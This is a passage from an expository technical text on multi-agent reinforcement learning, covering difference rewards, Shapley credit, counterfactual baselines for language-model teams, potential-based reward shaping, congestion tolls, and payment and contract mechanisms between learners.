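All four rewards are aligned, so alignment cannot explain the differences. The "every night" default does badly when agents attend once a week because it is so unlike any action they take, and it catches up at six nights because it is then close to the average action. The average default also worked over a wide range of temperatures, whereas the others needed more careful tuning. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer also varied the number of agents. Performance with the team reward was adequate with few agents but got worse as the number grew, while performance with the difference rewards declined much less.

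### The comparison with endogenised externalities

Economists have a standard remedy for problems like Braess' paradox, which is to make each agent bear the costs that its choice imposes on others. A congestion charge works this way. Economists call the remedy *endogenising externalities*, and the difference reward with absence as its default is a natural version of it. (VCG payments are a close relative.)

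In the bar problem, this reward always did worse than the one with the average default. Wolpert and Tumer conclude that the economic technique falls short because it ignores the signal-to-noise ratio. That criticism is fair when agents have to learn the consequences of their actions by trial and error, but it does not apply to agents who already understand those consequences, since both rewards produce the same equilibria. The better-performing reward also requires an agent to have attendance figures for the whole week instead of only its own night. The evidence comes from one stylised problem with very simple learners.

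### Credits that do not add up

Difference rewards measure how each learner's own action changed the result, but they do not divide the result among the learners. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three agents. Alone, agents 1 and 2 would each produce 4, and agent 3 would produce 1. Agents 1 and 2 together produce 11, either of them with agent 3 produces 8, and all three produce 14. If the default is for an agent to be absent, the difference rewards are $14-8=6$ for agents 1 and 2 and $14-11=3$ for agent 3. They sum to 15, one more than the team produced, because they count part of the benefit of working together more than once.

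The error can be much larger. If two robots can move a crate only together, each gets credit for the whole job, as it did with marginal contributions. If either could move it alone, each gets 0, because the other would have done the job anyway.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does divide the result exactly. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time and averages each agent's contribution over all possible orders. Let $v$ give what any group produces, let $n$ be the number of agents, and let $B_\sigma$ be the group already in the team when agent $i$ joins in order $\sigma$. Agent $i$'s share is

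$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\Big(v(B_\sigma\text{ with }i)-v(B_\sigma)\Big)$$

Agent 1 contributes 4 if it joins first, 7 if it joins second and 6 if it joins last, which averages 5.67. Agent 2 gets the same and agent 3 gets 2.67, for a total of 14. An agent's difference reward is its contribution when it joins last.

An exact calculation requires $2^{n-1}$ groups for each agent, or 524,288 for a team of 20, so researchers usually sample some of the orders. A fair share also may not be an aligned reward. Suppose agent 1 can use method A, which produces 10 with agent 2's help and nothing alone, or method B, which produces 8 either way, while agent 2 produces nothing alone. Method A is better for the team, but agent 1's Shapley value is $(0+10)/2=5$ under A and $(8+8)/2=8$ under B, so it would learn to use B. Its difference reward is 10 under A and 8 under B, which favors A. Credits that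 add up to the team's result are useful for dividing that result among the agents, but they can mislead agents that learn from them.

### From difference rewards to counterfactual baselines

Computing a difference reward requires a formula or simulator for the system value, and a sensible default action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a method that needs neither. COMA trains a neural network called a *critic* to predict the team's future reward $Q(s,a)$ from the full system state $s$ and every agent's action. The critic is needed only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations.

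COMA is a policy-gradient method, which means that it directly adjusts the probability $\pi_i(a_i)$ with which agent $i$ chooses each action. It raises the probability of actions that have a positive *advantage*:

$$A_i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i')\,Q\big(s,(a_i',a_{-i})\big)$$

The sum is the average predicted reward over the agent's own possible actions, with the others' actions held fixed. Suppose three actions have predicted rewards of 12, 10 and 4, and the agent chooses them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The average is 9.5, so the advantages are 2.5, 0.5 and −5.5.

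This is the aristocrat utility again, computed from predictions, but here its dependence on the agent's own policy does no harm. A policy gradient weights each action's advantage by the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. A baseline $b$ that is the same for all of the agent's actions therefore contributes

$$\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i)\,b=b\,\nabla\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

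on average, so subtracting it reduces the noise without changing the expected direction of learning.

A critic with a separate output for every joint action would be impractically large, since five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. COMA's critic instead takes the other agents' actions as input and gives one output for each of a single agent's actions, so it needs only ten outputs. Foerster and colleagues tested the method on battles in the video game StarCraft, where each learner controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. COMA did significantly better on average than other methods of the same type, and its best teams were competitive with central controllers that could see everything. However, a critic that misjudges the actions an agent did not take will assign the wrong credit.

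### Credit in teams of language models

Engineers now train teams of language models that work on tasks by exchanging messages, usually scoring only the final answer. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, warn that a shared score can encourage free-riding, since a model that adds nothing still earns the reward when its partner succeeds. They train pairs in which one model thinks about a mathematics problem and the other solves it, and credit each model by comparing the pair's result with the result without that model. This often improves accuracy, although the gains vary across models and datasets.

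Researchers have also used Shapley values to reward cooperative learners. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) described it as an open challenge to turn these values into training signals for language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a Shapley-based credit for each model with a team reward and a reward for using tools efficiently.

Engineers can rerun a text-based task from an earlier point, which they can't do with robots or road traffic. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this in a method called C3, described in *The Trace Is the State*. If a log contains everything that the models read, C3 can return to any message, replace it with another that the same model might have written, and let the team finish the task again. It repeats this several times for each alternative. A message's credit is its average final score minus the average for the alternatives.

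Removing a message measures something slightly different, because later models then receive an input they would not normally get. Chen and colleagues prove that this shifts the credit of every alternative at that point by the same amount, and that more runs do not reduce the shift. The shift therefore cannot change which message earns the most credit, but it does distort comparisons between different models or different points in the conversation.

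Chen and colleagues checked C3's accuracy against a reference ranking of alternative messages, which they made by running each message 16 times. C3's ranking, based on four separate runs per message, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. This is close to the 0.73 correlation between two such references. A critic trained on C3's runs reached only 0.29.

They then tried three ways of training a team of two small open models, one to plan and one to solve. The table shows the percentage of problems the teams solved on three sets of mathematics problems, averaged over five training runs.

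| Source of credit | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned critic | 69.3 | 3.3 | 92.9 |
| One score for the whole run | 74.5 | 5.3 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 93.4 |

These teams could write only short messages. When Chen and colleagues allowed messages four times as long, C3 improved on the untrained team by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the critic. C3 also generated 37% less text during training, because it regenerates only the messages that come after the one it is evaluating.

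Credit is harder to measure in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the runs for the opening message in half and checked whether the alternatives ranked in the same order in both halves. The correlation was 0.64 with two models and 0.01 with ten. The noise roughly doubled, but the correlation fell mainly because the opening message in the ten-model chain had almost no influence on the final answer, so there was very little credit to measure. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) adds that this kind of credit requires more computation as runs get longer and include more messages. *COSAC* (2026) avoids additional scoring by fitting a sum of separate contributions, one for each agent.

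C3's guarantee also depends on a complete log. If a model has changed an outside database or sent an email, restoring the text does not undo that action, so the rerun may start from a situation that never existed.

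## Reward shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

Difference rewards help a learner identify which of its actions mattered, but they help little if it hardly ever receives a reward. A robot that receives a reward of 10 for reaching a distant loading bay may wander for thousands of steps before it first gets there. Engineers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. These extra rewards reflect the engineer's beliefs about good behaviour, and they can easily lead the robot to learn the wrong behaviour.

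The standard example comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their learner had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they explain that they first rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The learner rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the bonus again on every lap. (Devlin and colleagues retell the story with a bonus for staying balanced, but the original passage is about progress towards the goal.)

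### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot cause this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem more promising. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

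where $\gamma$ is the learner's own discount factor. Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs the learner what it gained.

To see why this works, add up the extra rewards over a whole sequence of states $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Discounted to the start, the bonus for entering $s_1$ and the charge for leaving it one step later are both worth $\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)$, so they cancel. The same happens at every later state, so only the charge for leaving the starting state remains. The learner cannot change where it starts, so every plan loses the same amount and the best plan stays the best. The starting potential plays the same role as the term $h_i$ in a Groves payment, which an agent's report cannot affect.

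For example, suppose three states, A, B and the goal G, lie in a row, with $\gamma=0.9$. From A the learner can only move to B. From B it can go back to A or on to G, which earns 10 and ends the task. Let the potentials be 5 at A, 8 at B and 0 at G. The extra reward is then $0.9\times8-5=2.2$ for moving from A to B, $0.9\times5-8=-3.5$ for moving back, and $0-8=-8$ for reaching G. The table compares these extra rewards with a flat bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal.

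| Plan, starting at A | Original total | With the flat bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to G | 9.0 | 14.7 | 4.0 |
| Return to A once, then go to G | 7.3 | 14.9 | 2.3 |
| Move between A and B for ever | 0 | 15.8 | −5.0 |

The flat bonus makes endless looping the best plan, as it did for the bicycle. Shaping with the potential lowers every total by 5, the potential of A.

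The ideal potential is the optimal value function $V^*$, here 9 at A and 10 at B. Each correct move then earns 0 in total and turning back earns −1.9, so the learner can recognise a mistake from the next reward alone. An engineer who already knew $V^*$ would not need the learner, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues made one for a grid where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a longer task, in which the learner had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on the number of flags already collected.

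### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the problem. Some other bonuses are still harmless. In the example, the straight route would have remained best with a flat bonus below about 2.7. But a designer who does not know the rewards and transition probabilities cannot tell in advance which bonuses are small enough.

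The proof constructs a task in which a given bonus makes the learner prefer the worse option. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) uses three states, where the learner can go from state 1 to state 3 directly or through state 2. A bonus that is not potential-based can add a different total on the two routes, say 3 more for the detour. If the task itself gives 1.5 for the direct route and nothing for the detour, the direct route is better by 1.5 without the bonus, but the detour is better by 1.5 with it. The same construction works for a difference of any size, with the task reward set to half the difference.

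### Several learners: the same equilibria, a different outcome

When several agents learn together, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The natural goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged.

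The proof holds the other agents' policies fixed. Shaping then changes agent $i$'s total reward by the same amount, $-\Phi_i(s_0)$, for every sequence of states and actions, so the agent's best replies don't change. Since an equilibrium consists of best replies, the equilibria don't change either. Each agent can have its own potential, and some can have none. Lu and colleagues proved the result independently and added the converse, which holds because their three-state construction also works as a game in which only one player's action matters.

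The learners may still end up in a different equilibrium. In *Q-learning*, a common method, an agent keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a fixed potential has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the starting estimates. Shaping thus changes a learner's initial estimates but not its objective. A single learner that keeps trying every action in every state eventually corrects those estimates. With several learners, each one's initial estimates affect its early behaviour, the others adapt to that behaviour, and the group may settle before any of them has corrected its estimates.

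Devlin and Kudenko show this in a small coordination game. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and -10 if they do not. Choosing the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is choosing the risky branch and then matching actions. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 would do better on the safe branch.

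The agents learned to match 72% of the time without shaping, and 100% of the time with a potential that rose along the path to a match. When Devlin and Kudenko instead gave the mismatch the highest potential, the agents never learned to match. They settled on the safe branch rather than the mismatch, probably because their early mismatches had taught agent 1 to avoid the risk. A last group did settle on the mismatch, after receiving flat bonuses for entering the risky branch and the mismatch state, with no deduction for leaving.

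Shaping could also help the two robots that remain idle because neither can move the crate alone. A potential that is higher when both are at the crate would make them more likely to try pushing together. The idle equilibrium would still exist, and a poor potential could make the robots more likely to end up in it.

Preserving the equilibria doesn't guarantee that learners reach one. Garrido-Merchán describes a class of games in which agents that adjust their policies independently by gradient steps do converge to an equilibrium. This class includes every team with a common reward. A game in the class stays in it after potential-based shaping, because the shaping shifts all of an agent's values in a given state by the same amount.

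### Potentials that change and episodes that end

A designer may want to revise the potential during training, as better information comes in. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe on one condition. The learner must pay on leaving a state the same potential that it received on entering it, even if the state's potential has changed in between:

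$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t)$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the learner arrived in $s$ and $s'$. Suppose the learner in the three-state example enters B when its potential is 8, and the designer lowers it to 6 before the learner leaves. If the learner then pays only 6, it keeps a discounted profit of $0.9\times2=1.8$, and the sum no longer collapses.

The potential never has to stop changing, contrary to an earlier opinion that learners could not converge before their rewards did. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials drawn at random at every step. A single learner in a maze still found the shortest route, 41 steps long, but took longer to learn it. In the coordination game, now with a safe branch worth only 5, unshaped agents learned to match less than 10% of the time, and agents with random potentials did so more often. The random rewards carried no useful information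 but changed what the agents explored. Even potentials heavily biased towards the mismatch never made the agents settle on it.

A changing potential has no equivalent set of starting estimates, because the table would have to anticipate changes that have not happened yet.

The other condition is that in tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the learner keeps a bonus that is never subtracted. Suppose state B also had an exit H that ends the task and gives no reward. If H had a potential of 12, leaving through it would earn $0.9\times12-8=2.8$, more than the $10-8=2$ for reaching the goal. Devlin and colleagues prevent this by adding a last step to every episode, in which each agent moves to an absorbing state and has the potential of the state it left subtracted from its reward.

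### A hundred agents on a beach

Potential-based shaping and difference rewards address different problems, so Devlin and colleagues (2014) combined them in two ways. Let $G(s)$ be the system value in state $s$, and $G(s_{-i})$ the system value without agent $i$. *Counterfactual as Potential* (CaP) keeps the team reward and uses $G(s_{-i})$ as the potential, so the designer does not have to write one:

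$$r_i=G(s')+\gamma\,G(s'_{-i})-G(s_{-i})$$

*Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (DRiP) adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward:

$$r_i=G(s')-G(s'_{-i})+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

An agent's total reward under CaP is the total team reward minus a constant, by the telescoping argument. CaP therefore keeps the equilibria of the team reward, but it also keeps the noise in the total team reward. DRiP keeps the equilibria of the difference reward.

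They tested both on a beach with five sections. A section with $x$ visitors adds $x\,e^{-x/7}$ to the system value, so its ideal capacity is seven. Half of the 100 agents start on one section and half on another, and each can stay or move to a neighbouring section. As in the bar problem, there are far too many agents. Spreading them evenly gives a system value of about 5.7. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, which gives 10.3.

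Over 30 runs in which each agent moved once per episode, agents rewarded for their own section's enjoyment did poorly. The team reward was significantly better, and the difference reward was better still. Adding CaP to the team reward improved results, but adding a hand-written potential improved them more. DRiP produced the highest system value and converged 23.8 times faster than the difference reward alone. A group of agents counted as converged once it stayed within 5% of its own final average for ten successive episodes.

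The 23.8-fold speed-up mostly measures how quickly agents adopt a solution that the designer already knows. For each agent, the hand-written potential was 10 on one section, chosen by the agent's number. Seven agents had the first section as their target, seven the second, 72 the middle one, seven the fourth and seven the last, which is the best arrangement. Every agent could reach its target in one move. Going there initially earned an agent 9 more in shaping rewards than going anywhere else, while the difference reward in this problem never exceeds 0.87.

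The same potential did not produce this result with the team reward, where it led to a lower final value than a potential that drew every agent to the middle section. The agents apparently needed the clearer signal of the difference reward to keep to the good arrangement once the shaping rewards had cancelled out. Devlin and colleagues also tried potentials that spread the agents evenly or drew them to slightly overcrowded sections. The overcrowding potential lowered the final system value with both rewards, but DRiP with this potential still did as well as the team reward with its best one. They give no speed-up figures for the weaker potentials.

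When agents made five moves per episode instead of one, the hand-written potential became much less useful with the team reward, and CaP overtook it. DRiP still performed best.

### A hint instead of an answer

The largest gain in final performance, 196%, comes from a different experiment, in which the potential contains much less information. Four agents start near the centre of a 100-by-100 grid and have to observe four points near the corners. One point, chosen at random, is worth 5 and the others 1 each. Only the best observation of each point counts, and an agent more than ten cells away sees nothing. The potential is the agent's distance from the centre.

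The potential encourages agents to move outwards, which helps because an agent that wanders near the centre gets no reward from any point and so has nothing to learn from. Adding it nearly tripled the system value achieved with difference rewards alone, even though it does not specify which corner each agent should visit or where the valuable point is. However, the potential happens to suit this layout, and would steer agents the wrong way if the points were in the middle.

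In this large grid, agents rewarded only for their own observations did better than agents with plain difference rewards, because they seldom got in one another's way. Adding the potential to these local rewards also helped, but DRiP did better than this combination.

Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP when a designer needs the guarantee about equilibria and DRiP when performance matters more. They infer from the necessity theorem that difference rewards must change the equilibria in some problems. The theorem does not quite prove this, because it holds the bonus fixed while varying the task's reward, whereas a difference reward changes with the system value. But the conclusion is right for sequential problems. In the example of the robot that can open a gate for another, a difference reward calculated separately at each step gives no credit for opening the gate, although the team reward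 does.

### Learning the potential

Designers often lack the knowledge to write a useful potential, so recent work tries to generate one automatically. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a vision-based potential, and *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the theory of potential-based shaping to justify how it redistributes rewards. *MARS-RA* (2026) compares agents' contributions to their team and turns the resulting scores into a potential that changes during training.

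All three rely on the guarantee for equilibria, which holds however bad the potential is. The guarantee doesn't cover every method that uses the name. *MARS-RA* also cites a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues for converting any extra reward into a changing potential. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the optimal policy, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) points out. Behboudian's group instead shrinks the extra rewards to zero by the end of training.

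*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the original reward instead of adding to it. The method ranks complete runs by the rare rewards the agents received, and trains a neural network to give step-by-step rewards that produce the same ranking. The agents learn from these rewards, their new runs improve the network, and the cycle repeats. Abboud and Gal prove that if the new reward ranks all runs exactly as the old one did, each agent's best replies stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria.

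The theorem assumes a deterministic environment because ranking runs correctly is not enough when chance plays a part. Suppose three runs are worth 0, 1 and 10, and the network scores them 0, 9 and 10, which keeps them in the right order. An agent choosing between the middle run for certain and an even chance of the other two should take the gamble, which is worth 5 on average instead of 1. But an agent using the network's scores would choose the middle run, because 9 is more than the gamble's average score of 5. Other agents who randomise their actions cause the same problem. A network trained on a limited number of runs will also get some rankings wrong.

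In tests where several agents had to find paths through a grid, the method reduced how much experience they needed, especially when rewards were rarer and there were more agents. But when the agents explored too little, they sometimes fell into repetitive movements that the learned reward then reinforced, as with the circling bicycle. More exploration reduced this problem.

The equilibrium guarantee also applies only to the game, and not to the algorithm that plays it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods and examines whether the guarantees hold under common features of modern training, such as rescaled rewards and *replay buffers*, which store old experiences for reuse. If a buffer holds a bonus for entering a state that was computed from an old potential, and the penalty for leaving is computed from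 a newer one, the two no longer cancel. How fast a potential can change without making learning unstable remains an open question.

### When every equilibrium is bad

Because potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, it can help learners find a good equilibrium only if one exists. The *prisoner's dilemma* has none. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same constant from all of an agent's payoffs, so defecting remains the better choice under any potential.

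Rewarding both agents with the sum of their payoffs does change the equilibrium. Each agent then gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 2 if both defect, so both cooperate. Garrido-Merchán notes that this is a different game. An engineer who sets the agents' rewards can make that change first and then add a potential.

If the same two agents play repeatedly and care enough about the future, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, because each can punish the other for defecting. Shaping can then help the agents reach that equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman in which one shaped agent led an unshaped one to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

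If all six drivers in the example of Braess' paradox kept to the old routes, each would have a travel cost of 83, but any one of them could reduce it to 81 by switching to the shortcut. As long as drivers care only about their own travel costs, no potential can make the old routes an equilibrium, but a toll of more than 2 on the shortcut would.

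## Payments and contracts that change what self-interested learners settle on

A city that puts a toll on a shortcut is pricing something it can observe, and drivers learn from experience which route now suits them. The city does not choose the drivers' goals, as an engineer does when training a fleet of robots, or rely on drivers to report private information, as a taxi dispatcher's mechanism does. Software designers face the same situation when learning programs belong to different owners, because nobody can rewrite all of the programs' objectives.

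### Tolls and the price of anarchy

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example in 1920. Many drivers travel between two towns. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everybody ends up on it and every journey takes an hour. If only half of the drivers used it, their journeys would take half an hour, and the average for all drivers would be $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75$ hours. The average, $(1-x)+x^2$, is lowest at this split, $x=1/2$.

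In a road network, the *price of anarchy* is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total travel time. Here it is $1/0.75=4/3$. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it can't exceed 4/3 in any network where each driver is a negligible share of the traffic and travel times rise linearly with traffic. It can be much higher when congestion sets in suddenly. If the narrow road took $x^{10}$ hours, the price of anarchy would be about 3.5.

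In the original example, one more driver on the narrow road adds congestion proportional to $x$, because each driver already there loses a little time. A toll worth $x$ hours makes the newcomer bear that loss. Drivers then compare $x+x$ hours on the narrow road, counting the toll, with 1 hour on the wide road, and traffic settles at $x=1/2$. They don't need to know the formula to reach this split. If 60% of them are on the narrow road, the trip and toll together are equivalent to 1.2 hours, so some will find the wide road better.

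The toll restores the optimum, but it doesn't by itself make drivers better off. Those on the wide road still spend an hour, and those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour. The gain goes to the city as revenue, worth an average of 0.25 hours per driver. If the city shares it equally among all drivers, whichever road they take, everyone's cost falls to 0.75 hours.

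### Promises that nobody collects

In *K-Implementation*, which first appeared in 2003, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game or fine the players, but can promise them payments that depend on what they do. The players believe these promises, and the outsider can see their actions. The only other assumption about the players is that they avoid *dominated* actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

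In one example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of what it would get there alone. An outsider who wants them to choose different providers promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. These promises make the fast provider better for agent 1 and the slow one better for agent 2, whatever the other agent does. The agents therefore choose different providers, and the outsider owes neither payment.

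An outcome has a *k-implementation* if suitable promises lead the agents to it and cost the outsider at most $k$. If $z$ is the desired list of actions and $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible cost is

$$k(z)=\sum_i\max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i,z_{-i})-u_i(z_i,z_{-i})\big]$$

Each term is the most that agent $i$ could gain by deviating from $z$ while the others keep to it. The outsider must actually pay the agent that amount. All other promised payments apply to situations that will not arise, so they cost nothing. An outcome therefore costs nothing to implement exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium.

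Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so making it one has a price. In the version used earlier, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Each agent therefore gains 2 by defecting, so the total price for both is 4. The table compares this with what someone could do with the power to fine defectors or to make a defector compensate a cooperator.

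| Rule | Payoff from cooperating if the other cooperates / defects | Payoff from defecting if the other cooperates / defects | Money that changes hands once both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 3 / 0 | 5 / 1 | – |
| The outsider pays 2 for cooperating | 5 / 2 | 5 / 1 | 4 |
| The outsider fines a defector 2.5 | 3 / 0 | 2.5 / −1.5 | 0 |
| A defector pays a cooperator 2.5 | 3 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 1 | 0 |

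All three rules make defection a dominated action. Rewards are expensive here because the outsider has to keep paying for good behaviour, whereas a fine that works is never collected. The outsider spends 4 to raise the agents' combined payoff in the game from 2 to 6. The agents could have paid that 4 themselves if they had been able to make a binding agreement.

These calculations assume that the agents understand the offer. An agent that learns by trial and error responds only to rewards it has received, so a promised payment affects its behaviour only if it sometimes takes the action that triggers the payment. A designer therefore has to consider how such agents learn as well as what would be best for them.

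### Choosing payments by their effect on the next learning step

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) adds a planner to a game between learners. After each round, the planner sees what the learners did and hands out extra rewards or punishments. With no limit on its payments, the planner could turn the game into a team problem by giving each learner the sum of the others' rewards, as the simplest Groves payment does. The aim is to find a scheme that needs smaller payments.

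Ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor way to train the planner. Its payments do not change the system value in the round in which it makes them, so it gets no immediate signal that a payment was useful. They work only by changing what the agents learn. Baumann and colleagues therefore have the planner look one step ahead. Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of learner $i$'s policy, $V_i$ its expected payoff from the game and $V_i^p$ its expected payoff from the planner. The learner moves its parameters in the direction that raises its total payoff fastest:

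$$\Delta\theta_i=\eta_i\,\nabla_i\big(V_i+V_i^p\big)$$

where $\eta_i$ is its step size and $\nabla_i$ the gradient with respect to $\theta_i$. The planner adjusts its own parameters $\theta_p$ to raise the system value $V$ that will result after these changes, which gives approximately

$$\Delta\theta_p=\eta_p\sum_i\eta_i\,\big(\nabla_p\nabla_i V_i^p\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_i V$$

The last factor shows which changes in learner $i$'s behaviour would benefit the system. The factor before it shows how the planner's payments affect the direction in which learner $i$ changes. If more cooperation would help, for example, the planner raises the reward for cooperating.

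The tests used two learners, each with a single parameter that set its probability of cooperating, initially 25%. Over 4,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, learners without a planner almost always ended up defecting, while those with one ended up cooperating. The planner began by rewarding cooperation, which cost little while cooperation was rare. Once the learners mostly cooperated, punishing the occasional defection cost less, so the planner switched from rewards to the fine in the table above, and the amount it handed out per round fell towards zero.

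The method was much less reliable when the planner had to estimate the values from samples instead of calculating them exactly. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then reached only 61%, and the average payment per round was about four times as high.

### Learners that pay one another

Agents that can pay one another do not need a planner. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) tests this in a game called Escape Room. An agent that leaves through the door earns 10, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever, and the agent pulling it loses 1. The best total for two agents is therefore 9. Self-interested learners never reach it, because pulling the lever only lowers an agent's own reward.

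Letting agents reward each other through an extra action helped only sometimes. A learner judges an action by what follows in the same episode, but rewarding another agent changes that agent's behaviour only after many further updates, usually in later episodes. In Yang and colleagues' method, LIO, each agent therefore trains a separate neural network to decide what rewards to give. Training repeats three steps.

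1. The agents play an episode and update their policies, counting the gifts they received as part of their reward.
2. They play another episode with the updated policies.
3. Each giver adjusts its gifts according to how they changed the recipients' policies, and how those changes affected its own earnings in the new episode.

If $\phi_i$ stands for the parameters of agent $i$'s gifts, $\hat\theta_j$ for recipient $j$'s updated policy, $J_i$ for the giver's earnings from the game and $L_i$ for the total it gave away, the adjustment follows the gradient

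$$\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla_{\phi_i}\hat\theta_j\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta_j}J_i-\alpha\,\nabla_{\phi_i}L_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much giving costs. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the maximum of 9, and groups of three, in which two have to pull the lever, came close to 8. The agents also did well in Cleanup, a standard test in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. One agent specialised in cleaning and the other picked nearly all of the apples and paid the cleaner.

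The version of Cleanup that Yang and colleagues used may have been too easy. *D3C* (2020) reports that ordinary learners without gifts reached the highest possible total in that version, although Yang and colleagues had found that such learners did poorly. The Escape Room result does not depend on this comparison. *D3C* adds that LIO is hard to scale because each giver needs to know the policies and earnings of all the others. Yang and colleagues showed that agents can estimate the others' policies from their behaviour, but the agents then learned more slowly.

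Gifts can also benefit the giver at the recipient's expense. In a prisoner's dilemma between a LIO agent and an ordinary learner, the LIO agent rewarded the other for cooperating and then defected itself. Together they lost about 3 per round, compared with 2 if both had cooperated. LIO's gifts are also not quite like money, because their cost counts when the giver learns what to give but is not deducted from the reward that trains its policy.

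### Contracts that the agents sign

An agent that can only make gifts is free to withhold them once the other agent has done its part. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents commit to transfers beforehand. One agent proposes a contract, which lists transfers of reward for particular actions in particular states. If every agent accepts, the transfers apply automatically for the rest of the game. Otherwise, the agents play without a contract. The transfers sum to zero, so no reward has to come from outside the group. Agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes the reward they get for it. The last row of the prisoner's dilemma table is a contract of this kind.

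Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can see the full state and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible system value. (*Subgame-perfect* means that no agent would gain by changing its policy in any state, including states that the agents never reach, so that nobody relies on empty threats.) Suppose agent $i$ makes the proposal. Let $W^*$ be the highest possible system value and $V_j^0$ what agent $j$ expects without a contract. Agent $j$ will reject anything worth less to it than $V_j^0$, so agent $i$ can get at most

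$$W^*-\sum_{j\neq i}V_j^0$$

The agent proposing a contract can penalize every departure from the best joint policy and charge the other agents a fee for signing. It then keeps all of the total reward above what the others could have had without the contract, so it wants that total to be as high as possible.

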